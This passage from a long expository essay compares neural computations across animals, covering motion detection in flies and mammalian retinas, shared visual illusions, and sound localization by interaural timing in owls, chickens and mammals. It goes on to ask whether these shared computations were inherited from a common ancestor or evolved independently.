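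A starburst cell as a whole has no preferred direction of motion, but each of its spokes does. Calcium imaging showed that the outer end of a spoke responds more to motion away from the cell body than to motion towards it. The outer end also releases GABA, so different parts of one cell signal different directions.

A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion gets most of its inhibition from spokes that point left. Leftward motion runs outwards along those spokes, so they release GABA, which blocks the excitation that the ganglion cell receives from bipolar cells. Rightward motion runs inwards along them, so they release much less GABA and the ganglion cell fires.

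A spoke's preference comes partly from the time signals take to travel along it. Suppose a signal takes 20 milliseconds to reach the tip from an input near the cell body, and 10 milliseconds from an input halfway along. If light moving outwards reaches the two inputs 10 milliseconds apart, both signals arrive at the tip at 20 milliseconds. If the light moves inwards, they arrive at 10 and 30 milliseconds. Calcium channels that open only at a high enough voltage then turn this difference in overlap into a larger difference in GABA release.

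In mice, the excitatory inputs are on the inner part of each spoke, which suits this mechanism. In rabbits, they cover the whole length, and the inhibitory inputs also reach further out. Simulations suggest that both arrangements produce direction selectivity and that each may suit the speeds at which images cross the retina in an eye of that size.

Inhibition also helps, but how much it matters depends on the stimulus. Drugs that block GABA greatly reduce the direction preference of mouse starburst spokes but do not abolish it. The preference also stays strong when starburst cells cannot release GABA, so mutual inhibition between them is probably not its main source. Some ganglion cells keep a preference even when inhibition from starburst cells is weak and equal on all sides, because starburst cells also release acetylcholine, which excites ganglion cells. The mammalian retina seems to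 use several mechanisms at once.

Not all vertebrates use starburst cells in this way. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024) discusses the discovery that zebrafish have starburst cells and a second pair of similar cell types. None of these cells appears to be strongly selective for motion.

Most of what researchers know about direction selectivity in primates comes from the cortex. Mauss and colleagues describe direction-selective neurons as a basic unit of the visual cortex in all mammals, including primates, but say it is unclear how much the retina's direction-selective cells contribute to them. Further along the visual pathway, an area of the macaque's cortex contains neurons that respond to motion across much of the visual field, as the fly's tangential cells do. This similarity in what the neurons respond to does not show that a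 primate's cortex multiplies or vetoes signals as the fly does.

### The two circuits side by side

Borst and Helmstaedter (2015), in *Common circuit design in fly and mammalian motion vision*, identified three features that the fly's optic lobe and the mammalian retina share. Both extract motion separately in ON and OFF pathways. Within each pathway, both compare signals that have different time courses. Both then merge the pathways, which yields four groups of neurons, each responding to bright and dark edges moving in one of four directions.

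The evidence for the first feature is strong in both animals, but the second now looks less similar between them than it did in 2015. Wiring diagrams then suggested that slow and fast bipolar cells contacted different parts of a starburst spoke, much as slow and fast neurons contact different parts of a T4 dendrite. Mauss and colleagues report that a later reconstruction showed no such clear division, and that two sets of recordings showed no difference in the timing of the inputs. The delay seems to arise inside the spoke instead. Both circuits still compare an earlier signal with a later one, but they probably create the delay differently.

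The four directions are also a simplification. *Populations of local direction-selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion*, an imaging study of T4 and T5 cells, distinguished six subtypes and found that the preferred direction within each one shifts gradually across the visual field. These patterns match the way the scene flows past a fly as it moves. Ganglion cells in the vertebrate retina have a similar arrangement, so the detectors of the two animals appear more alike in purpose than the four-direction description suggests.

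| | Fruit fly | Mouse and rabbit retina |
|---|---|---|
| First direction-selective site | Dendrites of T4 and T5 cells | Dendrites of starburst cells |
| Main source of the delay | Input neurons with different speeds | Probably travel along the dendrite |
| Enhancement of the preferred direction | In T4, excitation during release from inhibition; unknown in T5 | Excitatory signals that add up at the tip of a spoke |
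| Suppression of the null direction | GABA released onto the T4 or T5 cell | GABA released by starburst cells onto ganglion cells |
| Where ON and OFF signals merge | Tangential cells, which cover a large area | Ganglion cells, which cover a small area |

According to the Max Planck Society, the fly's merged signals already reach neurons that can change its course through the wing muscles, while the mouse's go on to higher brain regions, where they combine with other information.

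### Illusions that flies and people share

Illusions, the kind of behavioural evidence Marr preferred for telling algorithms apart, offer another way to compare the two systems. In the reverse-phi illusion, a pattern swaps light for dark each time it steps sideways and appears to move backwards. The Hassenstein-Reichardt detector produces the same error. If a bright spot at *A* counts as 1 and a dark spot at *B* as −1, then *A*′*B* is −1, the output for leftward motion, although the pattern stepped to the right.

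People and flies are both subject to the reverse-phi illusion. *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly* (Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues, 2017) reports that T4 and T5 cells are sensitive to some combinations of brightening and darkening. Separate ON and OFF pathways therefore don't prevent the illusion, as they should if each carried only one of these signals. The paper's model also explains why the flies' turning reverses again at extreme speeds.

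Flies and humans also share an illusion in which certain still patterns, made of repeated steps or gradients from dark to light, appear to drift or rotate. *Mechanism for analogous illusory motion perception in flies and humans* (Agrochao, Tanaka et al., 2020) showed that flies turn as if such a pattern were moving, and that silencing T4 and T5 together abolishes the effect. Both cell types respond to stationary edges, and their contributions do not quite cancel. If this imbalance causes the illusion, silencing only one type should alter it, and this is what happened. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, flies turned the opposite way with T4 silenced and more strongly with T5 silenced.

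Agrochao and colleagues could not silence neurons in people, so they had participants watch moving light or dark edges for a while, which should temporarily weaken the response to that kind of edge. This changed the strength and direction of the illusion, as expected if humans have a similar mechanism. The evidence is much weaker than in the fly. The experiment had only 11 participants, and according to Medical Xpress (2020), the results also suggested that the visual system is more complicated in humans.

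Mather and Cavanagh (2025), in *Pupil dilation underlies the peripheral drift illusion*, offer a rival explanation for the illusion in people. The drift comes in episodes of a few seconds after a blink, an eye movement or the pattern's first appearance. After each of these events the pupil narrows briefly and then widens, which in their measurements raised the light reaching the retina by about 15% on average. The longer the widening lasted, the longer participants saw the pattern drift. When Mather and Cavanagh varied the brightness of a still pattern in the same way, it also appeared to move.

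Only four people took part, including Mather and Cavanagh, but their account explains why the illusion comes and goes in humans. It cannot apply to fruit flies, whose compound eyes have no iris. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a change in brightness would still have to act on motion-sensitive neurons to make a still pattern seem to move. But if pupil size does trigger the illusion in people, its cause is only partly the same in flies and humans.

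In *Afterimages drive a shared visual motion-reversal illusion in Drosophila*, Wu, Gou and Clark (2026) traced a third illusion through the fly's circuit. They showed flies a striped pattern that shifted in steps, with a blank frame between steps. Flies, like mammals, responded as if the pattern were moving backwards, and silencing T4 and T5 eliminated the reversal. Random patterns also produced it, so the regular spacing of the stripes was not the cause.

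Neurons upstream of T4 and T5 carried signs of an afterimage during the blank frames. An afterimage swaps light and dark, so multiplying it by the next image would give the wrong sign, as in reverse-phi. Dark blank frames suppressed the afterimage and eliminated the reversal in both neurons and behaviour, while light ones preserved or strengthened it. Standard motion energy models do not fully account for this illusion, because it depends on how the input neurons change the image before neighbouring points are compared.

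## Locating sound by timing in owls, chickens and mammals

Birds and mammals locate sounds by comparing the timing of signals from their two ears, much as a motion detector compares the timing of two light signals. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. This gap, the interaural time difference (ITD), is zero for a sound straight ahead and largest for a sound directly to one side. The maximum depends on head size and is about 120 microseconds for a gerbil, 300 for a cat and 690 for a person (Harper, Scott and colleagues, 2014, *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*).

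Humans and barn owls can tell apart sounds coming from directions only about 2 degrees apart (Carr and MacLeod, 2010, *Microseconds Matter*). This requires timing precision of tens of microseconds, although a single nerve impulse can last a millisecond or more. The auditory system preserves timing by phase locking, in which neurons fire at a fixed point in each cycle of the sound wave. The inner ear also splits sound into frequency bands, each handled by different neurons.

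### Jeffress's array

Birds compare the timing of signals from the two ears in the nucleus laminaris, and mammals in the medial superior olive, both in the brainstem. Neurons there act as coincidence detectors, firing most when signals from the two ears arrive together. Simply adding the inputs would not be enough, because two impulses from one ear would count as much as one from each. Carr and MacLeod compare the cells to an electronic AND gate, since badly timed input from both ears makes them fire less than input from one ear alone. Signals from the two ears arrive on separate dendrites, and potassium channels that open at low voltages make the effect of an input that arrives alone fade quickly.

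In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how neurons that detect coincident inputs could locate a sound. If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the signals from the two ears coincide at a neuron whose input from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to arrive. At a conduction speed of 7 metres per second, 0.7 millimetres of extra axon would provide that delay. In a row of neurons with different lengths of extra axon, each responds most to a different ITD, known as its best ITD. The position of the most active neuron then gives the direction of the sound.

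Fischer and Seidl (2014), in *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit*, describe the response of a bird's coincidence detector to a pure tone as

*r* = *A*[cos(2π*f*(ITD − ITD_best)) + 1] + *B*

Here *r* is the firing rate, *f* is the frequency of the tone, *B* is the lowest rate, and 2*A* is the difference between the lowest and highest rates. The response repeats with every cycle of the sound, so its peak is broad at low frequencies and narrow at high ones.

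In 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described delay lines of this kind in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris. In birds the path from the opposite ear is much longer than the path from the ear on the same side, whereas Jeffress drew them as equally long. Differences in the thickness and insulation of the axons adjust the conduction speed to compensate. Owls appear to use the slopes of the response curves as well as the peaks, so the most active neuron may not be their only guide to direction.

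### The balance between the hemispheres

Nobody has found a convincing map of this kind in mammals. Recordings from small mammals showed broadly tuned neurons, most of which respond best when sound reaches the opposite ear about one eighth of a cycle earlier than the other ear. At 500 Hz a cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, so the best ITD for these neurons is about 250 microseconds. That is twice the largest ITD a gerbil's head allows, so no single sound source could make such a neuron respond at its peak.

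The alternative to Jeffress's array is the two-channel model, in which direction depends on the balance of activity between the left and right hemispheres. The cosine equation can illustrate this model for a 500 Hz tone, with rates from 0 to 1 and best ITDs of 250 microseconds on opposite sides.

| Position of the sound | ITD (microseconds) | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
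| Straight ahead | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Partly to the right | 60 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| As far right as possible for a gerbil | 120 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The difference grows almost in proportion to the ITD. A neuron with a best ITD of zero would be much less useful here, because its response curve is almost flat near the peak. Its response would fall only from 1 to 0.99 as the sound moved from straight ahead to an ITD of 60 microseconds.

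Subtraction can give the same result for two different ITDs when the head is larger. For a person listening to the same tone, ITDs of 310 and 690 microseconds both give a difference of 0.58. The sum of the two channels is 1.40 for the first and 0.60 for the second, but the brain can use it to tell them apart only if it can correct for loudness, which also changes firing rates. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* (Encke and Hemmert, 2018) describes a simulation in which the difference between the hemispheres varied with loudness as well as ITD. A two-channel code therefore seems to need some form of normalization.

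### Tests on human listeners

*A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* (Encke and Dietz, 2022) tested the two-channel model on a task for which Jeffress-type models had worked best. Listeners try to detect a tone hidden in noise. When the noise is identical at both ears, inverting the wave of a 500 Hz tone at one ear lets them hear it at a level 15 decibels lower. The inverted tone makes the phase difference between the ears fluctuate, and listeners can detect this fluctuation.

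Encke and Dietz combined the two channels into a single quantity that we can picture as an arrow. Its angle represents the average phase difference between the ears, and its length represents how steady that difference is. In their model, people detect the tone when it moves the tip of the arrow far enough. A second pathway responds to the energy that the tone adds at each ear.

The model accounted for 98% of the variance in thresholds across eight listening studies when Encke and Dietz fitted its three constants separately to each study. They justified the separate fits by noting that the studies had few listeners and sometimes reported different thresholds for identical sounds. With one set of constants for all eight studies, the model accounted for 93%. The shared fit is the better test because it left much less room to adjust the model to the data.

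The result shows that explaining such data does not require an array of delay lines, but it does not show that people lack one. Seven of the studies measured the detection of tones in noise, and the eighth measured sensitivity to changes in the correlation between the sounds at the two ears. None tested whether listeners could locate a sound. The model also failed to reproduce a difference of about 4 decibels between inverting the tone and inverting the noise. It assumes precise normalization, and Encke and Dietz suggested several possible sources for this but could not identify which was responsible.

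Brain recordings give more direct support. Salminen, May and colleagues (2009), in *A Population Rate Code of Auditory Space in the Human Cortex*, played sounds in pairs and measured how much the first weakened the brain's magnetic response to the second. The results suggested that sounds on the same side activate the same population of neurons even when the sounds are far apart, whereas in Jeffress's array they should activate different neurons.

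Other evidence counts against a code with only two channels. Encke and Hemmert describe experiments in which damage to one side of a cat's auditory system mainly impaired its ability to locate sounds on the opposite side. If the brain had to compare the hemispheres, damage to either should impair localization on both sides. But the cats heard broadband sounds, which also offer cues other than timing, such as differences in loudness between the ears. Encke and Hemmert also cite studies in which decoders that used each midbrain neuron's individual response located sounds better than a two-channel decoder.

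Attention is also a problem for a two-channel code. An animal could attend to one place by boosting the neurons that represent it, but this code has no neurons reserved for a particular place. *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation* argues that the brainstem's signals may give rise to such neurons in the midbrain. If so, mammals may use different codes at successive stages of the same pathway.

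### What sets the delay in mammals

Physiologists also disagree about where the mammalian neurons' preferred delays come from. Carr and MacLeod report that the axon lengths reconstructed in cats cannot account for the range of preferred delays. One proposal is that inhibition, which these neurons receive from both ears, changes the shape of their voltage response to excitation and so shifts its peak.

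The main evidence comes from gerbils, in which blocking inhibition with the drug strychnine shifted the best ITD towards zero. Encke and Hemmert built a model based on this idea. With inhibition, the model's best ITD ranged from 470 microseconds at 125 Hz to 110 microseconds at 1.4 kHz. Without it, the best ITD was just the 100 microseconds of extra travel time they had built in. The model shows that timed inhibition could produce the shift, but it does not rule out other causes.

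In *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition*, Sierksma and Borst (2024) doubt that inhibition sets the delay. They attribute the effect of strychnine to its action on other ion channels. In their own experiments, they played clicks to each ear of young and adult gerbils and measured how long neurons in the medial superior olive took to fire. Across 71 neurons, the difference in travel time from the two ears had a correlation of 0.71 with the best ITD, so it could account for about half the variation.

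The average best ITD fell from 280 microseconds in gerbils about three weeks old to 40 in adults. Sierksma and Borst reproduced this shift in a simulation that strengthened synapses active just before the neuron fired and weakened those active just after. Nobody has observed this kind of learning at those synapses. Sierksma and Borst acknowledge that only further drug experiments could settle what inhibition does during development.

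The excitatory synapses themselves might also help shift the timing at which the neuron fires most. *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing* (Jercog and colleagues, 2010) reported that, in gerbil brain slices, excitation from the opposite side rose more slowly than excitation from the same side. A slower rise gives the potassium channels more time to open and weaken the response, which could produce such a shift. But the electrode on the opposite side was about 1.5 millimetres from the neurons, and the one on the same side only 0.5. Carr and MacLeod suspect that the impulses spread out in time over the longer distance, which would make the rise look slower.

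### Chickens and a map made of slopes

Chickens also have delay lines. According to Fischer and Seidl, signals from the ear on the same side reach all the neurons in a band of the nucleus laminaris at about the same time, while those from the opposite ear arrive progressively later along the band. This is close to Jeffress's circuit, but it does not show that chickens determine a sound's direction by which neuron is most active.

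The distance between a chicken's ears allows an ITD of only about 75 microseconds. An air passage between the middle ears increases this to nearly 200 microseconds at 800 Hz. At 500 Hz, 200 microseconds is a tenth of a cycle, so by the cosine equation a neuron with a best ITD of zero would still fire at 90% of its maximum.

Fischer and Seidl simulated 1,456 neurons with realistic noise to find the smallest change in interaural time difference (ITD) that each could signal. Below about 500 Hz, responses at the peaks of the neurons' tuning curves could not distinguish ITDs across the chicken's natural range. Responses on the slopes were more precise at every frequency. At 1 kHz, the best neurons could resolve about 20 microseconds on the slope, roughly four times as fine as at the peak.

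Palanca-Castan and Köppl (2015), in *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis*, reported 124 recordings from the nucleus laminaris of 25 anaesthetized chickens. Of these, 28 were from single neurons, 31 were from small groups of neurons, and 65 were of a local electrical signal that follows the sound wave and closely matches the responses of nearby neurons. The best interaural time differences spread well beyond the likely natural range, which does not fit Jeffress's original model. They also did not fit the two-channel model, which predicts that they cluster around one value.

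Palanca-Castan and Köppl then combined their results with earlier recordings and located the midpoint of each response slope. Above about 500 Hz, these midpoints were spread evenly across the natural range, and most of the slopes ran in the same direction. The chicken could therefore have a map in which the boundary between strongly and weakly firing neurons marks the direction of a sound. Earlier work had found an orderly arrangement of ITDs at the higher frequencies.

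At the lowest frequencies, the midpoints fell outside the likely natural range, and each side of the brain contained slopes running in both directions. Adding up the activity in each hemisphere would largely cancel the information, so the results fit neither a map of slopes nor the two-channel model. Palanca-Castan and Köppl concluded that no current model explained them. The conclusion rests on far fewer than 124 recordings, because the slope analysis required tests at several frequencies, which they ran at only 23 sites. Also, nobody had measured the chicken's natural range at very low frequencies.

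A companion study found that barn owl neurons remained consistent with Jeffress's model down to several hundred hertz. Palanca-Castan and Köppl suggested that a hunting owl needs to locate sounds more precisely than a chicken does, but they had no measurements of how well chickens locate sounds. *Cellular Strategies for Frequency-Dependent Computation of Interaural Time Difference* (Yamada and Kuba, 2022) cites behavioural work reporting excellent sound localization in chickens, which weakens this explanation.

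### Head size and frequency

Harper and colleagues tested whether owls and gerbils differ because the best code depends on head size and sound frequency, rather than because birds inherited one code and mammals another. They started with the ITDs that a head allows and calculated which set of best ITDs would let a population of noisy neurons measure them most accurately.

The best code depends on the sound's frequency multiplied by the animal's maximum interaural time difference (ITD), which gives the largest natural delay as a fraction of a cycle. Below about 0.12, the theory predicts two groups of neurons with best ITDs outside the natural range, as in the two-channel model. Above about 0.5, it predicts an even spread of best ITDs, as in Jeffress's array. In between, it predicts first a cluster around zero and then two groups inside the natural range. At 500 Hz the product is 0.06 for a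 gerbil and about 0.35 for a person, so their best codes should differ even for the same tone.

Harper and colleagues compared the theory with recordings from five mammals. In all five, most neurons tuned to the lowest frequency range had best ITDs outside the natural range, as the theory predicts but Jeffress's model does not.

| Animal | Maximum ITD (microseconds) | Upper limit of the lowest range (Hz) | Best ITDs outside the natural range |
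|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Macaque | 470–575 | 209 | 51 of 78 (65%) |

At higher frequencies, the guinea pig, cat and macaque showed the central cluster and then the two inner groups. This is the best evidence for the theory, because neither older model predicts that sequence. In the macaque, the best ITDs above about 1,000 Hz were not detectably different from an even spread. But some predicted clusters were missing, and the changes came at somewhat different frequencies than expected. The recordings also came from different parts of the brain, including the brainstem in gerbils and the cortex in macaques.

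Sierksma and Borst found that 65% of best ITDs in adult gerbils lay inside the natural range. This doesn't necessarily contradict the table, because most of their adult neurons responded best to frequencies of 1 kHz or more, above the frequencies the table covers. They conclude that gerbils use both slopes and peaks, with slopes more important at low frequencies and peaks at high ones.

Harper and colleagues compared five animals, all mammals, so their comparison cannot show that ancestry is irrelevant. Owls and chickens differ at low frequencies although both are birds, so ancestry alone does not determine the code. But chickens have orderly delay lines and gerbils apparently do not, although both have small heads and hear many of the same frequencies. Head size and frequency may explain which best ITDs (the time differences between the ears that neurons respond to most strongly) are useful,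 while ancestry affects how the brain produces and arranges them.

### One operation in several codes

Owls, chickens and gerbils all use arrival times to locate sounds, and all have neurons that detect coincidences, so they perform the same computation at these two levels of description. They differ in how populations of neurons represent direction, which in Marr's scheme belongs to the level of representation and algorithm. Direction can be read from the position of the most active neurons in an owl, perhaps from the position of a boundary in a chicken, and from the balance between the two hemispheres in a gerbil at low frequencies. Whether this counts as multiple realization depends partly on which level defines the kind.

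Yamada and Kuba report that the chicken's low-frequency neurons have long, finely branched dendrites, whereas a gerbil's usually have thick, mostly unbranched ones. Inhibition in the chicken mainly makes excitatory responses smaller and briefer, while in mammals it can also shift their peaks. Both animals use similar fast potassium channels to keep the coincidence window short.

A task of this kind can also be solved without coincidence detection. In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025) trained simulated networks to estimate the phase difference between two tones. Closer analysis showed that the networks subtracted pairs of signals to find where the signals cancelled. At first they had seemed to use coincidence detection, because they performed better when their neurons had shorter memories for past input. The test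 was much simpler than natural hearing, with pure tones at one frequency and a fixed level, but it suggests that the need to compare arrival times does not by itself explain why birds and mammals both rely on coincidence detectors.

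## Common descent or independent evolution

Birds and mammals may both detect coincidences because they inherited the method from a common ancestor, or because each lineage evolved it separately. The same question applies to motion detection and normalization, and the answer affects how much we can infer from finding the same computation in different lineages.

Suppose a lineage has a 50% chance of evolving a computation if it is a good solution to a common problem, and a 10% chance if it is not. Finding the computation in one lineage then favours its being a good solution by 5 to 1. If two lineages evolved it independently, the chances multiply to 25% and 1%, so the evidence favours its being a good solution by 25 to 1. But if a fly and a mouse inherited the computation from one ancestor, it evolved only once, and the evidence stays at 5 to 1 however many descendants have it.

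Inheritance counts for slightly more than this, because both lineages kept the computation for more than 500 million years, during which natural selection could have removed it. But animals also keep old features because newer ones have come to depend on them. Separate origins may count for less than 25 to 1. If both lineages inherited the same genes and cell types from their common ancestor, these may have made both more likely to evolve the same circuit.

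### What exactly is inherited

The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from a four-legged ancestor, but not as wings, which evolved twice. Claims about nervous systems need the same kind of distinction, because genes, cell types, circuits and computations can have different evolutionary histories.

Genes give the clearest cases of homology. *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments on a gene that flies and mammals both need to form the front of the brain. The human version restored brain formation in fly embryos that lacked their own, and the fly version could replace the mouse version.

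Cell types can also be very old. Lamb concludes in *Evolution of Phototransduction, Vertebrate Photoreceptors and Retina* that the photoreceptors in radically different eyes derive from a common ancestral type. He rejects an older estimate that they originated independently in at least 40 lineages.

A circuit is homologous only if the common ancestor's cells were already connected in that way, and a computation is homologous only if the ancestor's circuit already performed it. Zebrafish have starburst cells, but these do not seem to be strongly selective for motion, which suggests that species can share a cell type without sharing the computation. A lineage could also, in principle, keep a computation while gradually replacing the cells that perform it, so finding different cells in two lineages does not prove that the computation evolved separately in each.

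Deep homology is the use of inherited genes or cell types in structures that evolved separately. Eyes are the standard example. Related genes help build the eyes of flies and mice, and switching on one of these genes elsewhere in a fly's body can produce a working extra eye. Their common ancestor could have passed on this genetic programme without having anything like a fly's eye or a mouse's.

Not all biologists use the term this way. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth used it in 2013 for a bolder claim about inherited brain circuits, and *Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* applies it to the motion circuits of flies and mice. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, cite the same motion circuits as a case of convergence.

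### The case for common descent

Strausfeld and Hirth compared the central complex, a group of connected regions in the middle of an arthropod's brain, with the basal ganglia, a group of regions deep in the vertebrate forebrain. Both help an animal choose one action and keep to it. A cockroach whose brain has been cut off from its nerve cord still walks forward when something touches its abdomen, but cannot change direction in response to a new cue. In people, damage to the basal ganglia causes the movement problems of Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases.

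*Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan, Strausfeld and Hirth, 2015) sets out the comparison in detail. In the fruit fly, the first stage of the central complex has 18 modules, nine on each side, that represent different sectors of the space around the animal. The next stage combines the left and right maps. In the proposed scheme, modules then compete at a third stage, and the few that win influence the neurons that control movement.

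The basal ganglia also have parallel channels, which loop through other parts of the brain and can maintain, amplify or suppress the signals passing through them. Dopamine adjusts both systems. Both also develop from stem cells in the lower part of the embryonic forebrain. In both, the order in which neurons form helps determine their type.

Fiore and colleagues seem right to present a common origin as speculation. Any system that chooses between actions needs to represent several options and let them compete, so these similarities could have evolved twice. The developmental similarities are harder to explain by the task, but birth order also helps determine neuron types in many other parts of both nervous systems.

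*Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* found that certain steering neurons in flies work much like a group of neurons in the mammalian brainstem, and took this as support for deep homology. But it also noted that arthropods and vertebrates face the same physical problems, such as having to be both stable and manoeuvrable, which could have produced the similarity without any shared circuit.

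Bridi and colleagues looked for evidence in development. In vertebrate embryos, the boundary between midbrain and hindbrain lies where the activity of two genes meets, and the tissue around it forms parts of the brain involved in balance and coordination. The team found a place in the fly embryo where the activity of the related genes meets, and where several other genes are active as they are in vertebrates. They also reported that flies, mice and humans share stretches of DNA that control when and where such genes are active.

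To see what this part of the fly's brain becomes, the researchers permanently labelled its cells in the embryo and found their descendants in the adult. Many were in a centre that handles sound, gravity and touch signals from the antennae. The researchers then blocked the output of different groups of neurons in this centre and shook the flies to the bottom of a tube. Normal flies right themselves and climb. Flies with blocked neurons did significantly worse in all but one of the groups tested, and some had visible trouble with balance.

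The match is incomplete. The vertebrate boundary releases a signal that organises the surrounding tissue. Flies need related signals to maintain their boundary, but Bridi and colleagues found no evidence that these signals organise it. Producing extra signal had no detectable effect. The comparable tracing studies in mice had not identified particular circuits either, so the comparison covers regions and their functions, not wiring diagrams.

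### Shared genes without shared circuits

A 2023 review, *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla*, accepts much of the genetic evidence but draws the narrower conclusion that the front part of the insect brain develops from the same inherited region as the vertebrate forebrain and midbrain. It adds data from the red flour beetle, whose head development is more typical of insects than a fly's. Twelve genes form similar patterns in the early brain tissue of beetles and vertebrates, which would be very unlikely if the patterns had evolved separately.

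However, the review places the insect counterpart of the midbrain-hindbrain boundary one segment further forward than Bridi and colleagues do. It uses more genes and an earlier stage of development, when, according to the review, the similarities should be greatest. If its map is right, Bridi and colleagues traced cells from a region that does not correspond to the vertebrate boundary. The review also proposes no vertebrate counterpart for the central complex.

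The gene swaps show that a protein still works in a distant relative, but not that it builds the same structure there, so they do not establish common descent. One of the interchangeable genes is active behind the boundary in insects but in front of it in vertebrates. The connections between genes have changed too. Reducing *six3* activity in frog embryos lowers the activity of two other brain genes, but in beetles one of these becomes active over a larger area and the other does not change.

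On the same map, the compound eyes of beetles and grasshoppers develop from a different part of the embryo than vertebrate eyes do, and the brain regions for smell also differ in position. This suggests that the fly's motion detectors and antennal lobe were not inherited from the same ancestral structures as the mouse's retina and olfactory bulb. According to the review, ocelli, the small simple eyes on top of many insects' heads, are more likely to be related to vertebrate eyes.

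However, the fruit fly's compound eye seems to develop from yet another place, which the review explains as a later change in the fly's lineage. If the place where an eye develops can change within the insects while the eye remains the same organ, a difference in position between insects and vertebrates is weaker evidence against common ancestry.

### A retina from a single eye

In *Evolution of the vertebrate retina by repurposing of a composite ancestral median eye*, Kafetzis, Bok and colleagues (2026) propose that vertebrates lost their original paired eyes and evolved new ones. They start from the unusual mix of cell lineages in the vertebrate retina. Animals have two main families of photoreceptor, ciliary and rhabdomeric, which enlarge their light-sensitive surfaces in different ways. The paired eyes of most other animals rely on rhabdomeric photoreceptors. Vertebrate rods and cones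 are ciliary, while the retina's ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells seem to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors.

The New York Times (2026) describes the proposed steps. About 560 million years ago, our ancestors lived mostly buried in the sea floor and filtered food from the water. A patch of light-sensitive cells on top of the head tracked day and night and helped them keep the head at the right height. Some descendants began to swim, and cups that could sense where light came from formed on either side of the patch. The cups later moved to the sides of the head and became retinas, while part of the original organ survived as the pineal gland.

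Kafetzis and colleagues suggest that bipolar cells, which connect the two photoreceptor families, existed before the retina and have two separate origins. They propose that most OFF bipolar cells evolved from one ciliary lineage, and that the ON bipolar cells that serve rods evolved from a sensory cell with features of both photoreceptor families. Baden, a member of the team, told PsyPost that the retina predates the eye.

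If this is right, the mammalian retina's motion circuit evolved independently of the fly's, and so did its division into ON and OFF pathways and its lateral inhibition through horizontal cells. But much of light adaptation takes place inside photoreceptors, and both photoreceptor families may be older than the split between insects and vertebrates. One kind of gain control could therefore be inherited from a common ancestor even if another evolved separately.

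*Amphioxus, motion detection, and the evolutionary origin of the vertebrate retinotectal map* gives another reason to think that full motion vision evolved late. Amphioxus, a small, fish-like relative of the vertebrates, has a single frontal eye whose cells lie in rows, which allows only a one-dimensional array of receptors. An ancestor with such an eye could have compared points only along one line, so it could not have had separate detectors for up, down, left and right.

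In their squid atlas, Gavriouchkina and colleagues favour a scenario in which the common ancestor of squid, flies and vertebrates already had two types of visual interneuron. One gave rise to vertebrate bipolar cells and to neurons in the fly's medulla, the brain region that carries signals towards the motion detectors. But they base this on similar gene activity and explicitly do not claim that squid and vertebrate bipolar cells have similar roles in processing images. Even if their scenario is right, the motion circuits could have evolved independently, starting from related cells.

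The median-eye proposal is a reconstruction that needs further testing. Karthik Shekhar, who was not involved, told The New York Times that "the jury is still out" and suggested comparing cells in the pineal gland and retina of many vertebrates. If the two organs share an origin, their cells should have deep molecular similarities. Baden's group has begun to look for these in zebrafish. Fossils from 518 million years ago complicate the proposal, because some early vertebrates seem to have had a second pair of eyes on top of the head, with their own lenses and retinas.

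Vertebrates clearly inherited the parts of their retinas from a common ancestor. In *The extreme diversity of retinal amacrine cells has deep evolutionary roots*, Tommasini, Monavarfeshani and colleagues compared 24 vertebrate species and found 42 types of amacrine cell with counterparts across species. Motion detection in rabbits and mice should therefore count as one piece of evidence, not two.

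### Smell in locusts and mice

Insects and mammals both sort smell signals into glomeruli, but they detect odours differently. Insect odour receptors are themselves ion channels, whereas those of mammals belong to a different class of protein and act through chemical signals inside the cell. Insects pick up odours on their antennae, and mammals draw them in by breathing. These differences, along with the different embryonic positions of the two systems, suggest that much of their similarity evolved independently.

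Ling, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Conserved neural dynamics and computations across species in olfaction*, found another similarity. They recorded from 66 neurons in the locust's antennal lobe and imaged hundreds of glomeruli in the mouse's olfactory bulb. In both animals, most of the cells that responded to an odour fell silent when it ended, while cells that the odour had suppressed became active.

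Ling and colleagues compared the two patterns by treating the activity of all the cells at one moment as a vector with one dimension per cell. Unrelated patterns are about 90 degrees apart, and exact opposites are 180 degrees apart. The angle between the patterns during and after an odour averaged 107 degrees in locusts and 122 in mice, so the activity afterwards was partly the reverse of the response.

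This reversal affects the response to the next odour. When a second odour closely followed the first, cells that would normally respond to both responded to the first but much less to the second, which made the animal's responses to the two odours easier to tell apart. Traces of the first odour also lasted for tens of seconds.

A comparison of two species cannot show that they inherited this process from a common ancestor, although the paper's title calls it "conserved". The process may not need a special circuit. Neurons in many animals become less responsive after activity and rebound after suppression, and these properties are enough to produce some reversal.

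### Memory in the octopus and the fly

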